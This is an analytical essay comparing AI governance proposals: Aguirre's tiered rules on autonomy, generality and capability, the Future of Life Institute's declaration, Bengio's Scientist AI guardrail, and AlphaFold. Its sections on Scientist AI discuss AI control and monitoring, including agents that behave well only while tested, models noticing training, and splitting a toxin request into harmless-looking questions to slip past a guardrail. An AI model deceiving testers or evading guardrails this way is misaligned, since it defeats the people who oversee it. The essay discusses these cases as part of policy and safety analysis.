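Systems that are high in two properties have more uses and carry more risk, and Aguirre says managing them will take major effort. An appendix to his essay describes this effort, which would rely on safety cases, documented arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
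| One | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, a kill switch nobody can remove, and further requirements |

So the appendix is less strict than the rest of the essay, where Aguirre writes of prohibiting full AGI. A developer could in principle get permission to build a system with all three properties. Only models above a fixed amount of computing power face an outright ban, which would last until countries agreed to lift it. The two versions would have much the same effect for now, because Aguirre thinks nobody knows how to make AGI controllable, so nobody could supply the guarantee. But he allows that people may one day choose to build such systems.

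He also defines "strong" for each property:

- Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out long tasks or complex actions that matter in the real world without much oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so.
- Generality is strong if the system has a wide range of uses, does tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and can learn new ones.
- Capability is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to match them across a broad range.

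By these definitions, GPT-4 is strong only in generality. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned several different games, is strong in generality and capability. Self-driving cars are strong in autonomy but not in generality. Aguirre told the podcast Clearer Thinking in *AI* (2025) that they are "not that smart", which would put them in the tier for one property. But his written definition covers only how well a system does its own task, and Waymo's cars now have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If an ordinary licensed driver counts as an expert, Waymo's cars belong in the tier for two properties and need registration, a safety case and audits. This classification is an inference, and it implies that a system can move up a tier just by getting better at the same task.

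The essay gave no existing example of full AGI. Less than a year later, Claude worked unattended on Jack Clark's website, which seems to meet the definition of strong autonomy, and Claude is plainly general. Whether such a model now belongs in the top tier depends on the range of tasks on which it matches experts.

Aguirre makes one exception to assigning tiers by counting properties. He thinks an expert AI for virology should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, because of what someone could do with it. In this case he gives the task more weight than the number of properties, as Khlaaf would for any system.

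Aguirre's rules on liability come closest to the scope test. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm the systems caused, even if the developers had not been careless. They could avoid this strict standard by showing that their AI was weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable. Aguirre defines a narrow AI as one that its developers designed and trained specifically for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. This fits Gebru and Torres's view, but the definition leaves out the users and who chose the data. A developer who doesn't want to define a task can claim that the system is passive instead. The ethics writers require a defined task for every system, while Aguirre treats it as one of several ways to avoid the strict standard.

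Two of his measures concern where a model comes from, but neither requires anyone to look at the training data. His accounting rules cover small models trained on a larger one's output, adding the larger model's computing power to the total. He also suggests paying the people whose writing and other work went into the training data, mainly to spread the wealth.

### Involvement and guarantees

Aguirre thinks AI tools can be quite general and powerful as long as people keep meaningful control of them. On Clearer Thinking he distinguished control from good intentions. Parents try hard to keep their children safe, but the children don't control them. An employee may disagree with the boss about everything and still do what the boss says. He thinks most people want AI to be more like the employee.

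In Keep The Future Human, control means that people are deeply and centrally involved in what the system does and don't delegate key decisions to it. Aguirre thought most AI systems in early 2025 already met this requirement. It is stricter than Karnofsky's checklist, which requires only that a person take the action. A clerk who approves every loan an AI recommends, without reading the files, would satisfy the checklist but not Aguirre's requirement.

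Keeping people involved slows an AI system down. Aguirre compared this to asking someone who works a thousand times faster than you to design a fusion reactor. They would have to wait hours or days for your answer to each question, so they would probably start making the decisions themselves. He called autonomy and control "almost antithetical" for this reason. Gwern noticed the same delay and predicted that firms would remove people from the process to avoid it. Aguirre agrees that the market encourages this, and he wants laws to counter it.

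The other part of control applies to what a system does without people. Its developers must guarantee limits on its actions. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a numerical probability of something happening, together with a reason to believe the number. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already calculate and publish figures such as the mean time between failures.

A simple calculation shows how demanding this would be for an agent. Suppose an agent takes n steps, and each step has the same independent probability p of breaking a limit. The probability that it breaks a limit at least once is:

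1 − (1 − p)^n

To keep this below 1% over 10,000 steps, p has to be about one in a million. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need roughly three million steps without a violation, in tests that resembled real use. Even that result might not be enough for the planning agents that worry Cohen and colleagues, since they could behave well for as long as they knew they were being tested.

Aguirre therefore puts his hope in mathematical proof. Programmers would write a program and then prove that it has a certain property, such as that a person can shut it down. In 2025 he thought they could do this only for quite short programs and simple properties, but he expected AI to make much longer proofs practical. He called the project very ambitious.

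Someone has to state a property exactly before anyone can prove it, so Aguirre's guarantee depends on a specification, just as testing does for Gebru and Torres. They want developers to specify what the system is for, whereas he wants them to specify what it must never do. Developers could do the second without the first, since an assistant might provably stop when told to and still have no particular purpose. Aguirre's guarantee also applies only to the extent that a system acts by itself. Koenecke and colleagues measured how often Whisper invented text, which gave them a number with evidence behind it, but Aguirre's rule wouldn't require anyone to produce such a number for Whisper because it hardly acts at all.

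### From "controllable" to "purpose-built"

The institute used "tool AI" more loosely before Aguirre's essay. In 2024 Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded it, applied the term to AI that people can control. He wanted to ban the release of any system without a quantitative guarantee that people could control it, but he set no separate limit on autonomy. One reader objected that most people associate "tool" with something like a hammer, which does nothing until someone uses it, and suspected that Tegmark had only renamed safe AI. Another warned that a perfectly obedient assistant could produce catastrophic code in response to a single question. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would presumably ban completely unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. To address misuse, he had to add a limit on what the tool would do to his original requirement that people could control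 it.

Aguirre's essay made generality one of the three things to limit. The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, a scenario published a few months later, went further by favouring narrow systems. The institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, asked Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers to describe a plausible future built on tool AI with "limited agency". Aguirre was one of 13 people who contributed through interviews and comments, though the institute says contributors don't necessarily endorse the result. *AI Pathways* describes the tools as "often narrow in scope", which leaves room for general ones, and asks whether narrow AI could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. It favours narrow systems because they are less like AGI, which is a different reason from wanting something that testers can check.

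*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) no longer says that AI tools should be narrow. Its preamble calls for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools", but none of the principles that follow limits how general a tool may be. The declaration doesn't mention AGI, but it would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. It would also require an independent review before anyone starts developing a highly autonomous system that isn't obviously controllable.

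The declaration also loosens the rule about delegation. Aguirre had written that people shouldn't hand over key decisions, but the declaration lets people choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". A company that deliberately let an AI decide whom to dismiss might comply with that sentence, though it would clearly break Aguirre's rule.

Some of the other principles would help an ethics inspector. Companies would have to describe their systems' abilities and limits honestly, which Hadgu and colleagues say Meta failed to do for African languages. People could have their data removed from training sets. Anyone investigating a harm should be able to find out why it happened. Developers would have to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. But that last rule assumes developers will keep making general chatbots. It requires tests against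 a list of known harms, whereas Gebru and Torres want to know what the chatbot is supposed to do.

### What the signatories agreed to

By early December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed. The declaration's website lists four of them first: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The list shows that human control appeals to people on both the left and the right, though none of the four is known mainly for research on AI ethics.

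They also don't show whether prominent ethics critics signed. Meredith Whittaker's view would be interesting, since she is president of the messaging service Signal and co-wrote the paper arguing that small models often suffice. But even her signature would reveal little about scope, because the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) says that signatories "agree with the spirit of" the principles. They don't promise to build, buy or avoid any kind of system, so someone who wants to restrict AI to defined tasks and someone who sells general assistants could both sign.

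The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, published a separate statement alongside the declaration. The institute supports the declaration's five headings, but adds that nobody should treat the adoption of AI as inevitable and that workers should help decide when and how companies develop it. It also wants workers to have a formal voice in research and development. Similarly, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that affected communities should help set the field's goals. The declaration requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work and society, but gives workers no place in designing particular systems.

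### What "purpose-built" requires

*A Better Path for AI* is supposed to turn these principles into policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's spring 2026 newsletter, *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, the framework starts where the declaration stopped and brings in the principles of Aguirre's essay. The launch announcement, which appears to be reproduced on a signatory's blog (Donline, 2026), promises market incentives for "controllable tools over autonomous agents" and checks that get stricter as capability and risk increase. It describes Tool AI as capable, economically competitive and under genuine human control.

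The new phrase comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a podcast episode about the framework that the institute released on 11 May 2026. According to the episode's summary, Aguirre argues for "purpose-built AI tools under meaningful human control", along with liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. Neither the summary nor the announcement defines "purpose-built". In his essay, Aguirre wants limits on access to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, which is different from finding out whether a recogniser works for people with aphasia.

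Aguirre had explained the idea more fully on Clearer Thinking in July 2025. He said companies now build the most general and autonomous system they can, then look for problems to apply it to. He would start with the problem and ask what sort of AI it needs. Someone who wants help with a calendar doesn't also need a nuclear physicist and a virologist, and "you don't need Einstein to pick your recipes". A developer who followed Mitchell's advice to ask what, specifically, a technology should be useful for would also start with the problem.

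The two approaches might still lead to different systems. Aguirre's example of a well-chosen system is a personal assistant that is general but neither very clever nor very autonomous. He also concedes that generality is sometimes unavoidable. For example, a program that wrote only poetry would be hard to make without the broader skills of a language model. In Keep The Future Human he imagines developers using half their computing power for general training and half to make the model extremely good at a narrower range of tasks. The result could reasonably be called purpose-built, but it would fail the scope test on data, as do the African speech recognisers adapted from large general models.

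Judging from the institute's summaries and Aguirre's remarks, "purpose-built" seems to describe an aim of the design. A developer would have to choose a system to suit a problem, but wouldn't have to name the users or select and document the data. The institute's position is still closer to the ethics writers' than Karnofsky's was, because he was happy for a tool to answer any question.

### A matter of degree

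Aguirre's three properties all come in degrees, so a line between permitted and forbidden systems may be hard to enforce. Aguirre acknowledges this difficulty. He describes his categories as points along "continuous spectra" and admits that people will never all agree on whether AGI exists.

He doesn't always classify his examples the same way. In the essay, AlphaGo illustrates capability in a narrow, controllable system. But TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, a technology network's account of an interview with him, reports that he named AlphaGo and self-driving cars as systems that already show significant autonomy in narrow domains. If choosing moves in a game counts as strong autonomy, then MuZero is strong in all three properties and needs the same approval as AGI, which he surely doesn't intend. His definition avoids this by counting only actions that matter in the real world. An inspector therefore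 has to check what a program's output is connected to, as well as the program itself. For example, the same trading software would be passive in a market simulation but autonomous once it traded with real money.

The properties also affect each other. Aguirre warns that developers who push one of them very hard tend to raise the others, and that an extremely general and capable system may be easy to turn into an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make independently of capability, and recommends measuring the two separately. Both views can be right, because a developer can decide how much a product does by itself, but anyone who obtains the model can change that. Aguirre's definitions account for this by counting a system as passive only if it would stay passive after modest changes.

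A passive oracle may not meet that condition because, as Tallinn suggested in 2011, a short loop may be enough to turn a question-answerer into an agent. One can infer that a very capable general chatbot may be too easy to convert to count as passive, even if the version on sale never acts. As possible remedies, Aguirre suggests training models that are poor at planning ahead or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. The second would exclude the tool Karnofsky wanted, since its purpose was to tell people which action would work best. Scientist AI, which is meant to answer questions without acting, is a more developed attempt to solve the same problem.

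Aguirre addresses the problem of degree with several rules instead of a single cutoff. He told Clearer Thinking that liability should increase as a system combines more of the properties, while a simple image classifier should face no regulation. A doubtful system would get the stricter rule unless its developers could show that it was safe. For the most dangerous systems, he adds a limit on computing power, which he called "crisp and straightforward" because inspectors can measure it and countries can agree on it without arguing over definitions.

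Graded rules make some mistakes less serious. If an inspector wrongly puts a system with all three properties in the tier for two, its developers still have to register it, get a safety case approved and submit to independent audits. But strict liability either applies or doesn't, so a court would still have to decide whether a particular assistant was narrow enough to avoid it. Putting the burden of proof on developers means they lose when the evidence is unclear, and this rule is probably the most useful part of the answer.

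The computing limit is clear, but Aguirre calls it a blunt instrument and a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He cites a study in which the computing power needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, a system that just exceeded the limit today would need only about a hundredth as much computing power in five years, putting it well within the limit. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit and argue each time about which systems were dangerous.

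The scope test also has a problem of degree, because the ethics writers haven't said how specific a task must be. "Transcribe the speech of elders in the far north" is clearly a defined task and "help with anything" isn't, but a company might describe its product as "help office workers with documents", which is harder to classify. Khlaaf's method partly answers this, since a task is too vague if assessors can't list what could go wrong with it. To assess help with office documents, they would probably have to divide it into dozens of smaller tasks.

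## Scientist AI, a general system built to answer but not act

Aguirre accepts passive oracles, but an oracle might have goals and choose its answers to further them. Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning pioneer who signed the Future of Life Institute's declaration, thinks developers can prevent this by changing how they train AI. He and twelve co-authors propose a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would take questions on any subject and estimate how probable each answer is, without preferring one outcome to another.

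Scientist AI has three proposed uses. Scientists could use it to compare explanations and plan experiments. Companies could use it to check the actions their AI agents propose and block the dangerous ones. Researchers could use it instead of an AI agent to study whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent safely, since an agent might sabotage that research.

The authors divide agency into intelligence, goals and "affordances", the range of actions open to a system. They argue that a system needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI would have no goals and hardly any affordances, but as much intelligence as its developers could give it. The authors recognise that building less general AI would be an obvious way to reduce the risk, but they chose a general design because they want the benefits of general AI and think developers can get those benefits without giving the system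 goals.

### How it weighs theories

Scientist AI has two parts. A "world model" produces theories that could explain the data and gives each one a weight. An "inference machine" then answers questions by averaging over the theories.

A theory's weight is proportional to its prior multiplied by its likelihood. The prior halves with every extra bit of information needed to write the theory down, so it is higher for simpler theories. The likelihood is the probability of the data if the theory were true.

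Suppose several patients develop kidney damage after taking a new drug during a heatwave. One theory is that the heat caused the damage, and the other is that the drug did. The drug theory takes two more bits to write down, so its prior is a quarter as large. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Theory | Relative prior | Likelihood | Product | Weight | Risk if a patient takes the drug in winter |
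|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heat did it | 4 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 60% | 1% |
| The drug did it | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40% | 21% |

Let X be the question, Y the answer, D the data and T a theory. The inference machine should return:

P(Y | X, D) = sum over all theories of P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

Weighting each theory's estimate by the theory's probability gives 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.21 = 0.09, a risk of 9%. A system that relied only on the more probable theory would put the risk at 1%. A doctor who won't accept a risk above 5% would prescribe the drug at 1% but not at 9%. Ordinary training allows the mistake of relying on one theory, because a network can score just as well with one good explanation as with several.

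The same weights help with planning experiments. The most useful experiment is the one that is expected to reduce the uncertainty most, so the system would look for cases where the theories predict different results. In this example, it might suggest giving the drug to animals in a cool room, and people would decide whether to do so.

Real questions have far too many possible theories to list, so the authors would train a neural network to approximate the average, using made-up cases generated from the world model. AlphaGo learned in a similar way, by playing games against itself, but its programmers already knew the rules of Go, which fit on a page of code. Scientist AI would have to learn the rules of its world from data. The authors concede that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, and that nobody had shown they would work at the scale of the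 largest models.

Scientist AI is an attempt to build the prediction function that Karnofsky's tool-AGI lacked. It also partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that a powerful predictor might represent the world in terms nobody could read, because its theories would be statements in ordinary or formal language. But the inference machine would still be a neural network, and some of its quick answers would be hard to explain. Scientist AI's designers hope users could keep asking for more detailed reasons.

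### Why it shouldn't have goals

Developers first train a chatbot to imitate human writing, then reward it for answers that people like. Bengio and his co-authors think both steps can give it unintended goals. A system that imitates people may pick up their wish to survive, and one rewarded for pleasing them may learn to flatter or deceive.

To avoid imitation, Scientist AI's developers would record most text as facts about who said what. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company stating on a certain date that its product is safe. The training data would record only that the company made the statement, and the system would have to estimate separately whether the product is safe. The developers would record measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running code as plain facts. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*,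 call this step "contextualization". They list what it must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm.

Scientist AI's training would never reward an answer based on what happens afterwards. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of such rewards with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict Brazil's results. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A system rewarded when its forecasts proved correct would have the same incentive to influence the outcome. Scientist AI's developers could add the match result to the data for a later version, but they couldn't use it to reward the forecast.

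The design has further safeguards:

- Each properly posed question has one correct probability given the data and the prior, so the system has no room to choose between answers by their effects. If a question assumes something impossible, no correct probability exists, and the system should reject it.
- It keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder to pursue a long-term plan.
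- A theory with a hidden agenda takes more bits to write down. Ten extra bits make its prior 1,024 times smaller.

### What LawZero has done so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from donors and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that the nonprofit had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hadn't decided what its eventual product would be. That month LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate core parts of the system.

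LawZero's published work on Scientist AI is mostly theory. In mid-2026 it released a mathematical argument for the system's safety. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the argument, mentions experiments that could test the argument's assumptions but reports no results from them.

LawZero does list one experiment among its publications, on existing models from other developers. Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues disturbed a model's internal numbers while it processed one sentence, by blanking some of them out or adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Some could also learn from examples to distinguish blanking from noise. Developers sometimes use blanking during training, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able to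 notice when it is being trained. This makes Cohen's warning about agents that recognise tests more plausible, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI works.

LawZero's first aim is a guardrail, a system that checks what another AI is about to do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Under the 2025 plan, researchers would first adapt an existing language model, which by the plan's own account would not be perfectly reliable. The full Scientist AI, trained from scratch, would replace it later. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, told Patriquin that the organisation might build its methods into models from companies such as Cohere. If the 2027 products use an existing model in either of these ways, the mathematical argument may not cover them, because it assumes a system that never learned by imitation or from approval.

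### Putting it in a loop

Tallinn's loop, which repeatedly asks a predictor for the next action and carries it out, would also turn Scientist AI into an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that someone could do this unintentionally. The paper proposes using a second copy of Scientist AI to check questions and answers, but it also calls for laws and treaties, arguing that technical measures are not enough.

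In LawZero's example of the check, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the system puts the chance at 55%. Before anyone sees this figure, the system estimates how likely releasing it is to cause a harm on the designers' list, and compares that with the risk of withholding it. Here, releasing the figure has a 30% chance of causing such a harm, so the user gets no prediction.

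Someone who wanted the toxin might split the work into questions that each look harmless. The system's lack of memory helps prevent hidden plans, but it would also make this tactic harder to spot unless the surrounding software kept a record. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and questions designed to trick the system from their safety argument.

They also leave out the safety of agents built on top of Scientist AI, although LawZero is now researching such agents. In its design, ordinary code that people could inspect would handle actions such as searching or using other software. This is better than hiding the agency inside a neural network, but LawZero would then be building Tallinn's loop itself, with a guardrail inside it, and the system would no longer only answer questions.

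The 2025 plan requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone with such a guardrail would use the untrusted agent at all. One possible answer is that customers already have agents and want them to finish jobs, which a list of probabilities doesn't do. But the guardrail would then have to keep up with the largest AI companies' best agents, which would be difficult for an organisation with 40 people.

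### Answers that change the outcome

A system without goals can still influence people. Suppose a bank would probably survive the month if nobody panicked. If Scientist AI publicly puts the risk of failure at 2%, customers leave their money in the bank, and that forecast is about right. If it puts the risk at 90%, customers rush to withdraw, and that forecast may be about right too, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose between the two forecasts.

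The 2025 plan suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. That question has a single answer, but a regulator deciding whether to publish the forecast needs to know what would happen after publication. Bengio and colleagues would let the system predict the effects of each possible forecast. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, the surrounding software would choose between them by rules that people had written down and could audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this moves the choice from the predictor to that software.

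Whoever writes those rules therefore has some power over the outcome. Most people would want the forecast about a bank that avoids a panic, but choosing between two self-fulfilling forecasts about an election could help decide who governs. The list of harms raises the same issue, because Scientist AI could estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle but would have no commitment to it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object when researchers present political choices as technical ones, so they would presumably want the public to have a say in both the rules and the list.

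### Goals that training might still create

Even if developers never reward a system for its effects on the world, training might happen to produce a network with goals. This is close to Bostrom's worry that a powerful search could turn into something like an agent. Bengio and colleagues answer it with a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous system:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all the networks that training could start from are sorted into groups with about the same training score, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. To use invented numbers, if one network in a billion is dangerous and training makes such networks at most a thousand times more common, the probability is at most one in a million.

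They have a good reason to think R is tiny. They consider only harms that take many coordinated errors, or very large ones. To cause such a harm, a system would have to underestimate the danger on many questions, in ways that fit together. Random errors would hardly ever do this.

But a tiny R isn't reassuring by itself. Hardly any random networks can forecast the weather either, yet training produces ones that can. So the argument depends on C, which would be large if training reached networks with hidden goals much more easily than honest networks with equal scores. Bengio and colleagues think this would take an unlucky coincidence, because nothing in the training signal rewards harmful effects. They may be right, but their theorem assumes a limit on C instead of proving one, and nobody has published a measurement of C for a system of this kind.

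Perfect training would remove this gap, since the system would then give exactly the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to this, making it safer as it becomes more capable. In practice, training is never perfect, and a network may contain knowledge that it can't express in words. The design addresses this by having another component write out the reasons for an answer, which are then used to calculate it. Bengio and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem.

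### Any question from anyone

A Scientist AI without hidden goals could still make mistakes, as Whisper does when it invents sentences. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power from their safety argument. They also judge safety by what the system could predict from its data, so their argument doesn't establish that the data contain enough information about every danger. The data for Khlaaf's skin-cancer classifier didn't contain enough information.

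Averaging over theories should help because more theories remain plausible when data are scarce, so the system should express more doubt. A transcriber built this way might report that a passage was probably silence where Whisper would write a fluent sentence. But this only works if the correct theory is among those the system considers, and according to the 2025 paper, training could miss good theories.

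Gebru's objection that ChatGPT accepts any input and produces any output suggests how the ethics writers would judge Scientist AI. Scientist AI would accept a statement about almost anything, but its main output would be a number between 0 and 1, and its designers have defined mathematically what that number should be. Her objection therefore applies less strongly to Scientist AI than to ChatGPT.

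Testers could check some of those numbers. LawZero's example of an output is a 5% chance of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. If the system gives 5% to a thousand such statements, about fifty should turn out to be true, though one day's weather can't show whether 5% was right. Good results on weather wouldn't show that the system was reliable about kidney disease. Testers also can't directly observe what someone secretly intended, or what would have happened if the guardrail hadn't blocked an action.

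Scientist AI's developers would attach a source and a date to most claims in its data, which would make the data much easier to inspect than an ordinary collection of web pages. But nobody would have selected the data for a particular use. The source labels also wouldn't show whether the people who made the statements had agreed to have them used, and that consent matters greatly to Te Hiku Media.

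Scientist AI fails the scope test on task, users and context, and only partly passes on data and on the relation of input to output. It passes Karnofsky's test when a scientist reads its answers and decides what to do. It fails when used as an automatic guardrail, because stopping a payment or a drug order is an action and no person decides each case. Aguirre would probably count it as a passive oracle and apply his rules for systems strong in two properties, unless the loop made it too easy to turn into an agent. All these verdicts are inferences.

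### Limiting it to one use

Suppose a drug company used Scientist AI only to estimate whether new compounds would damage the liver. Its toxicologists would be the users, and they could test the system on compounds whose effects they already knew. This use would meet every part of the scope test except the one on data, and it would answer Gebru's argument that nobody can test a system without a defined task. It probably wouldn't satisfy her completely, since she also objects to building one giant model for many jobs.

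*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests narrower versions of Scientist AI. It notes that most research stays within one field, so a system trained only for that field might be enough for now. With well-chosen data, such a system could pass the whole scope test. For problems that need broader thinking, the paper suggests distilling a narrow system from a general Scientist AI, which would raise the doubt about data again.

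This weakens the scientific case for building the general version first. Its use as a guardrail is a better argument, because a system that has to foresee the harm from anything a general agent might do needs to know about almost everything. Calling the system a guardrail therefore describes its use but doesn't limit the questions it has to answer. A guardrail for software that only books hospital appointments could have a proper specification, with a list of permitted actions and known hazards like the one Khlaaf proposes. But Be Giant names Claude and Gemini as the kind of systems LawZero wants to watch, and their users may ask them to do almost anything.

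## AlphaFold and protein design models

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, only predicts the shapes that proteins fold into, a much narrower task than that of Scientist AI, which would put a probability on almost any statement. Writers from both the safety and ethics camps have used AlphaFold as an example of the AI they want more of. Newer models design proteins, or even whole genomes, to do what a scientist wants. These models also specialise in biology, and a person usually operates them, but some of the things they might help to design would be dangerous.

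### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read enormous numbers of sequences, but measuring one structure takes months to years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that scientists had measured the structures of about 100,000 distinct proteins but had sequences for billions.

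AlphaFold takes up to three inputs:

- the protein's own sequence;
- the sequences of related proteins, lined up so that matching positions share a column;
- the measured structures of a few related proteins, if there are any.

AlphaFold predicts the position of every atom in a protein except the hydrogens. It also gives each amino acid a score that estimates how reliable that part of the prediction is.

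The related sequences contain clues about shape. Suppose two amino acids are far apart on the chain but touch once it has folded. If a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may stop working unless the other shrinks, so the two tend to change together as the protein evolves. According to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun to rely on such clues by around 2010, as it became clear that simulating the physics wouldn't be accurate enough. AlphaFold builds a table describing how each pair of amino acids is related, then repeatedly revises it towards distances that are possible in real space. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C.

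DeepMind's researchers trained AlphaFold on protein structures released by 30 April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, a public database where scientists deposit the structures they have measured. They then ran the trained network on about 350,000 more sequences, kept the predictions it scored as most reliable, and trained a new network on both the measured structures and these predictions. The predictions made up three-quarters of the new network's training examples. The new network could have inherited the old one's mistakes, as speech recognisers trained on Whisper's transcripts can. To rule that out, the researchers needed to test it against answers from outside the company.

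### The CASP contest

CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, runs such a test every two years. It uses proteins whose structures laboratories have recently solved but not yet made public, so entrants can't train on the answers or look them up.

To score a prediction, one lays it over the measured structure and finds the distance d between the predicted and measured positions of each amino acid's central carbon atom. For N amino acids, the error is:

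RMSD = √[(d1² + d2² + … + dN²) / N]

Jumper and colleagues calculate the error over the 95% of amino acids that fit best. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's median error for the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) For all atoms, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5. They acknowledge that leaving out the worst 5% can hide real mistakes, but it does so for every entrant.

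The contest covered only 87 protein domains (sections that fold as units), so Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close match in its training data. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, larger than in the contest but still about the width of an atom.

The AlphaFold paper also reports that accuracy drops substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available, and that AlphaFold is much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins. These limits amount to an operating domain, and AlphaFold gives some warning when a protein lies outside it. Across 10,795 chains, its reliability score had a correlation of 0.76 with its actual accuracy. Whisper gives no such warning when it invents sentences, and Waymo's cars gave none when they drove into a construction closure.

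### Who wants more AI like this?

In a March 2026 talk at MIT, Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, offered AlphaFold as an alternative to the huge models that companies build in pursuit of AGI (MIT News, *What's the right path for AI?*). She called it a "small, task-specific AI model tackling a well-scoped problem" and said its "highly curated data sets" concern only that problem. She argued that it needs no fast supercomputing, because "the datasets are small, the model is small ...".

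Hao is right about the task, but "small" describes only some of the data AlphaFold uses. The Protein Data Bank is small by the standards of modern AI. AlphaFold also searches several databases for related sequences, and one of them covers 2.2 billion sequences, including proteins from soil and sea life. When Jumper and colleagues removed that database and another large one, the average score on the CASP proteins fell by 6.1 points out of 100, and a few proteins lost more than 20. Nobody had checked the billions of sequences one by one, but the paper lists the version of each database, the date of each download of the Protein Data Bank, and the steps that produced the largest collection, so an inspector could find out where the data came from.

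Training AlphaFold took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips. That is beyond many small organisations, but Aguirre estimates that AlphaFold used only a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, which strongly supports Hao's comparison with the largest language models.

On the safety side, Max Tegmark wrote in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that "Tool AI just won the Nobel Prize for its potential to revolutionize medicine". He didn't name AlphaFold, but that year's chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for building it, and to David Baker for designing proteins. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* also describes Tegmark as excited about AlphaFold. Tegmark favours such systems because people can control them and use them for specific goals. He wants driverless cars and customised education for the same reason, so he isn't asking for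 small models or curated data.

Aguirre's glossary lists AlphaFold under "Narrow AI" and reserves "Tool AI" for systems that combine narrow and general AI with guaranteed control, but the body of his essay includes narrow scientific models among the systems he would keep. He wants to give biologists and medical researchers powerful tools instead of building "a million digital geniuses" to replace them. He rates AlphaFold as strong in capability but not in generality. It also doesn't act on its own, so I infer from his rules that it would fall into his tier for systems strong in only one property and need no approval before training.

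Safety writers who favor narrow AI don't necessarily endorse AlphaFold. In its note on medical AI, MIRI doesn't mention AlphaFold, but it warns that a system pushed to keep improving at medicine will eventually become generally smarter. It calls medical facts "shadows cast by a larger world". AlphaFold's data consist of sequences and coordinates, which contain very little information about programming or human psychology. MIRI would therefore probably worry less about AlphaFold than about an AI that reads medical papers, though this is also an inference.

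The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project complains that publicity about AlphaFold has helped people defend "AI" in general on the grounds that it is curing diseases. A good reply is Hao's comparison, in her talk, of "artificial intelligence" to the word "transportation", which could mean a bicycle or a rocket. She said people must specify which technology they want more of. Praise for AlphaFold therefore doesn't apply to a chatbot, even one made by the same company.

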